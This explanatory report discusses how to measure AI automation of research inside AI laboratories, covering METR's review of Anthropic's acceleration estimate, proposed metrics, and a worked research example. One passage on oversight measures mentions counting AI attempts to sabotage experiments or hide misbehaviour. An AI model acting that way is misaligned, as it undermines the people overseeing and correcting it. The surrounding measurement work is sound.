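The public version of Anthropic's August report said research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied research at 1.97 times the old pace. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative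 than "less than two".

METR has a good point. The public wording was consistent with 1.97 but equally consistent with 1.3, so readers could learn little from it about how close the company was to its threshold. Reasonable analyses of the same scores range from 1.1 to 2.9, so no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

The companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. METR also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning, which is meant to come before the danger.

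In early November, Anthropic stated in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, the company can meet the threshold before any measurement shows that the pace has doubled.

Companies have a practical reason to act on expectations. Measuring the rate of progress takes several models, so a company that waited until it observed a clear doubling might confirm it only after months of faster progress. But outsiders can check an expectation even less well than an observation, and Anthropic's redactions included its forecasts for future models.

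## What these metrics would show inside an AI laboratory

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered one company. Outsiders could follow AI research more easily if every laboratory regularly reported the same measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen such measures. The paper comes mainly from GovAI, an organisation that studies AI policy.

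The measures cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI improves and whether people can still oversee the work. To measure oversight, a laboratory would, for example, count the times an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment or hide misbehaviour, and list the actions that AI systems may take without a person's approval. Chan and colleagues worry about an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The company with the doubling target had a mild version of this problem, because its pull requests tripled while written comments from reviewers became rarer.

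Six of the fourteen are close relatives of the measures in the earlier cases. The ratings in the table are Chan and colleagues' own.

| Measure | Possible sign of more automation | Ease of collection | Commercial or personal sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials comparing people and AI | AI does best without people | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Larger reported gains | High | Low |
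| Researchers' time | More hours spent directing and checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of computing power | A larger share for the laboratory's own AI agents | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital's share of research spending | A rising share | High | Moderate |

Surveys are among the least reliable of these measures, but they are already common, probably because they are the easiest to run and publish.

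### What each measure costs and how it can mislead

In a trial, people, AI systems and teams of both would do the same research tasks. If AI systems working alone beat the mixed teams, people add little to those tasks. Such trials are expensive because the laboratory has to recruit experts, agree on how the mixed teams work and run all the groups in parallel. The result also depends heavily on the tasks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, in April 2026 nine Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap on an AI safety problem for about $18,000, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

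METR found much less on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from two interviews and an AI's assessment of past entries that people need very roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. It then let AI agents work on the problem alone. At best, they were better value than people only up to a budget of about $3,000, enough to buy about a 1.2% improvement from a person. Contestants had already found many improvements, which probably made this a harder test than a fresh problem. The test also didn't measure how much the agents could help a person.

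Chan and colleagues would survey staff about each kind of task separately and compare teams. If AI doubled the speed of the team that trains new models but barely helped the safety team, safety research could fall behind even though both teams had become faster. The survey costs little, though people tire of answering. Answers can overstate the gains from AI, as METR found, but they can also miss some. If AI now fixes a researcher's broken experiments, she may stop thinking of this as part of her job and leave it out when she estimates how much time AI saves her.

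To measure how researchers spend their time, software would look at what is on their screens and sort their hours into activities such as designing experiments, writing code and reviewing AI output. Someone would have to build this software and persuade staff to accept it. METR (2026) instead surveyed technical workers about how they divide their time, which is easier but relies on memory.

Time records would also help to test Kwa's model, which implies that researchers now spend little of their time coding if code is a poor substitute for other research work, and most of it if code is a good substitute. Even rough records would show which is closer to the truth. But they wouldn't show how tiring an hour of checking AI output is, or capture the thinking a researcher does away from the desk. A change in the company's priorities could also change how people spend their time without any new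 automation.

**Headcount.** Personnel departments already know how many researchers a laboratory employs, and outsiders can estimate the number from sites such as LinkedIn. If AI replaces researchers, a laboratory should need fewer of them. Before that, though, AI may make each researcher more valuable and so give the laboratory a reason to hire. A growing research staff therefore doesn't show that automation is slow, and a shrinking one may only mean that the company is short of money. Chan and colleagues would also track how much performance varies among researchers, because a few people who use AI very well might become far more productive than the rest. They suggest salaries, commits or computing budgets as proxies, all of which have obvious faults.

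**Distribution of computing power.** A laboratory uses its chips to train models, run experiments, serve customers and run agents for its own staff. If the agents' share grows faster than the customers' share, AI is probably doing more of the research. Laboratories track their chips closely, so most of the work in measuring these shares is sorting chip use by purpose. The shares can also change for other reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure systems that August. In the following week, the chips allocated to one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, so the total hardly changed.

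Spending is also an imperfect proxy for computation, since a dollar spent on experiments may buy less of it than a dollar spent on final training runs. Epoch AI points out that experiments leave chips idle more often, because jobs fail and researchers need time between runs.

**Capital's share** is spending on computing power for research divided by all research spending. It can be calculated from ordinary accounts. If a laboratory spends $600 million on chips, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else, capital's share is 60%. If the laboratory then moves $60 million from salaries to AI agents, the share rises to 66%. It would also rise to 66% if chips became 30% more expensive and nothing else changed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a price rise of that size over four months in early 2026.

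### Who has adopted them

OpenAI and Anthropic have published measures that overlap with the proposal, though neither has published the full set. In September 2026, OpenAI reported how much its researchers use agents, how many experiments they run and which kinds of work they delegate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company allocates computing power.

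The meaning of the 26 percent figure in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) depends on how the company defines "leads" and how it weighs large tasks against small ones. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 research tasks and rates AI's role in each from 0 (unused) to 5 (autonomous). "Leads" is level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. A laboratory could reach that level on many small tasks and still depend on people for the few most important ones.

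Companies collect these numbers themselves, so they could understate automation to avoid regulation or overstate it to impress investors. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's assessment was already a step in this direction.

The laws that Chan and colleagues describe require some disclosure, but not of measures like these. California requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to disclose the computing power used to train a model. Epoch AI found that final training runs take only a small share of research spending on computing power at the three companies it examined, so the EU requirement leaves out most research computing.

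Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive measures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. OpenAI goes further and says the law should require companies to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI.

### One research project, step by step

A single project shows how much of this work DORA, SPACE and code telemetry would miss. Suppose Mara, a researcher at an AI laboratory, wonders whether a model would learn faster if its training texts went from easy to hard. Her project takes 20 working days:

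1. She spends three days reading and talking to colleagues, and chooses this idea over two others.
2. She spends two days designing the experiment, including what result would count as a success.
3. She spends four days writing code and merges two pull requests.
4. She waits five days for chips, and the test models then train for two days.
5. She spends three days analysing the results. The new order seems to help, but part of the gain disappears when she looks more closely.
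6. She spends a day deciding with her manager whether to try it on a larger model, run more checks or drop it.

The next table assumes that the laboratory uses ordinary measures for each SPACE dimension: a staff survey for satisfaction, software reliability for performance, commits and pull requests for activity, reviews and documents for communication, and delays and interruptions for efficiency. "Survey" means that a step is recorded only if someone asks about it.

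| Step | DORA | Satisfaction | Performance | Activity | Communication | Efficiency | Code telemetry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing an idea | No | Survey | No | No | Partly | Survey | No |
| Designing the experiment | No | Survey | No | No | Partly | Survey | No |
| Writing code | Partly | Survey | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting for chips | No | Survey | No | No | No | Yes | No |
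| Analysing the results | No | Survey | No | Partly | Partly | Survey | Partly |
| Deciding what to do next | No | Survey | No | No | Partly | Survey | No |

Only four of the 20 days leave a clear trace in code telemetry. The analysis leaves a trace if Mara commits the scripts that draw her graphs. DORA's metrics miss most of the project, because much research code runs a few times and never reaches a customer. The laboratory could count the start of each experiment as a deployment. This would give it a useful measure of how quickly researchers get experiments running, but wouldn't show whether the experiments were worthwhile.

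An agent that cut Mara's coding from four days to one would shorten the project from 20 days to 17, and a dashboard might show that coding had become four times as fast. But suppose that on day three an AI assistant finds a published result showing that the idea can't work. Mara drops the project and saves the remaining 17 days. She looks less productive because she merges no pull requests for it, even though this help saved her more time.

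Some of Chan and colleagues' measures would cover the missing steps. Time records would show how long Mara spent on her choice and how long on the analysis. Another of their fourteen measures is a short survey on AI's role in each important decision, such as the launch of a large training run. The survey could be added to the form managers use to approve the run. But researchers might understate how much they relied on AI, and the survey wouldn't show whether the decision was good.

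### Rapid adoption with flat delivery

Mara's new assistant would have appeared in logs of AI use on the first day. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for less total time than researchers worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median member of the research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. This is very strong evidence of adoption, but three hours an agent spends on a mistaken approach add as much to the total running time as three hours that produce a finding.

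Suppose two laboratories start with the same results, buy the same assistant, and each have enough chips for 20 experiments a month. One uses the assistant mainly to choose experiments, and the other uses it mainly to write code.

| Per month | Both, before | AI helps choose experiments | AI helps write code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers who use the assistant daily | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Pull requests merged | 60 | 60 | 120 |
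| Lead time for changes | 2 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| Change fail rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Experiments run | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Results that improve the next model | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The two laboratories have identical usage logs. Delivery metrics improve at the laboratory whose research hasn't sped up and stay flat at the one that finds twice as many useful results.

Besides measuring total use, OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January 2026, most of the output was code. By August, agents also did much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. However, word counts are a poor guide to influence, because a one-sentence recommendation about which experiment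 to run first could redirect a month of computing, while a thousand-line script may be routine.

A better approach is to test the choices themselves. Anthropic looked at difficult moments in real research sessions and asked whether Claude could pick a better next step than the researcher had. The Next Web reports that in November 2025, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time. Because Anthropic picked difficult moments, the figure doesn't show how good Claude's choices would be in a typical week. But a rising score would be more relevant to Mara's first and last steps than any count of pull requests.

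### Two readings of flat metrics

If use of an AI assistant rises sharply in a laboratory while delivery metrics stay flat for a year, one explanation is that the assistant has had little effect so far. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to spread slowly, because people and organisations have to change how they work before a new ability makes much difference. Laboratory researchers may still have to wait for the same approvals and compete for the same chips. Chen and Stratton's finding that companies wrote more code without clearly finishing more tasks fits this view well.

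METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation, the search for more efficient ways to compute something. METR calls this something of a puzzle, because earlier that year researchers had used a simple model to beat the best known results on all five problems they tried. The measure tracks discoveries, so a focus on shipping software can't explain the lack of acceleration. But the public record excludes methods that AI companies keep secret.

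The rival explanation is that the laboratory is using the wrong metrics. DORA's metrics were designed to judge how well companies release software, and they don't cover most of Mara's project. That is true, but the same argument could excuse any disappointing result, so anyone who believes that research has sped up while delivery is flat should be able to name something else that ought to have improved, and by roughly when.

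Chan and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility. AI might do nearly all the research tasks while one human step, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace of research. Measures of automation would then be high even though progress had barely accelerated. Automating that last step would hardly change the measures but could suddenly make progress much faster, so slow progress up to that point would be a poor guide to what comes next.

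### Two readings of rising metrics

Output is rising steeply at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they used to, and in August 2026 OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025.

On an optimistic reading, researchers can now test ideas they once had no time for. OpenAI says many of its staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. Consistent with that impression, its researchers post fewer requests for technical help in support channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. This evidence is harder to inflate than a line count, since nobody gains by not asking for help.

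A sceptic could argue that the extra output is worth less. A researcher can split one experiment into five small ones, as a developer can split a pull request. She can also run tests she would previously have dismissed as pointless. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to rise less than these counts. It also notes that its computing power has grown a lot since 2025, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

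Even a real acceleration may not be mostly due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. Accounting for the added chips lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's tentative 80% to less than half. AI's share depends partly on how it is defined, because the company would have bought some of those chips only because AI had made its researchers faster.

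### What would tell the readings apart

The most useful addition would be another of Chan and colleagues' measures, the amount of computing power needed to reach a fixed test score. Better methods reduce that amount. If they used to cut it to a third each year, doubling the pace of research on methods would cut it to a ninth each year. Mara's discarded idea wouldn't count against her on this measure, and padded code or pointless experiments wouldn't improve the result.

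| | Computing power needed falls at the old rate | Falls faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Delivery metrics flat** | AI has changed little so far | Delivery metrics miss the gain |
| **Delivery metrics rising** | Output is inflated, or something else limits research | The gain is real |

The laboratory has to wait for new methods to reach a model, because until then every gain will look like inflated output. It also has to compare training runs of similar size, because some methods save more computation in larger runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. A laboratory that only bought more chips could therefore seem to have found better methods.

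If approvals and habits are what slow teams down, as believers in slow diffusion argue, a team that gets simpler rules but keeps the same AI model and chips should speed up. If it doesn't, the organisation probably wasn't what held it back.

The laboratory could test whether AI itself improves the choice of experiments without asking anyone to give up AI for coding. Whenever chips become free, the researcher and the AI each name the experiment they would run next, and the laboratory picks one at random. It later checks which results still hold in larger models. If 10% of the researchers' choices and 20% of the AI's led to something useful, the trial would need about 200 experiments of each kind, or 400 in total, for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 experiments a month, that would take 20 months, and the AI model would be long out of date by the end. A laboratory that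 runs hundreds of small experiments a week could finish within weeks.
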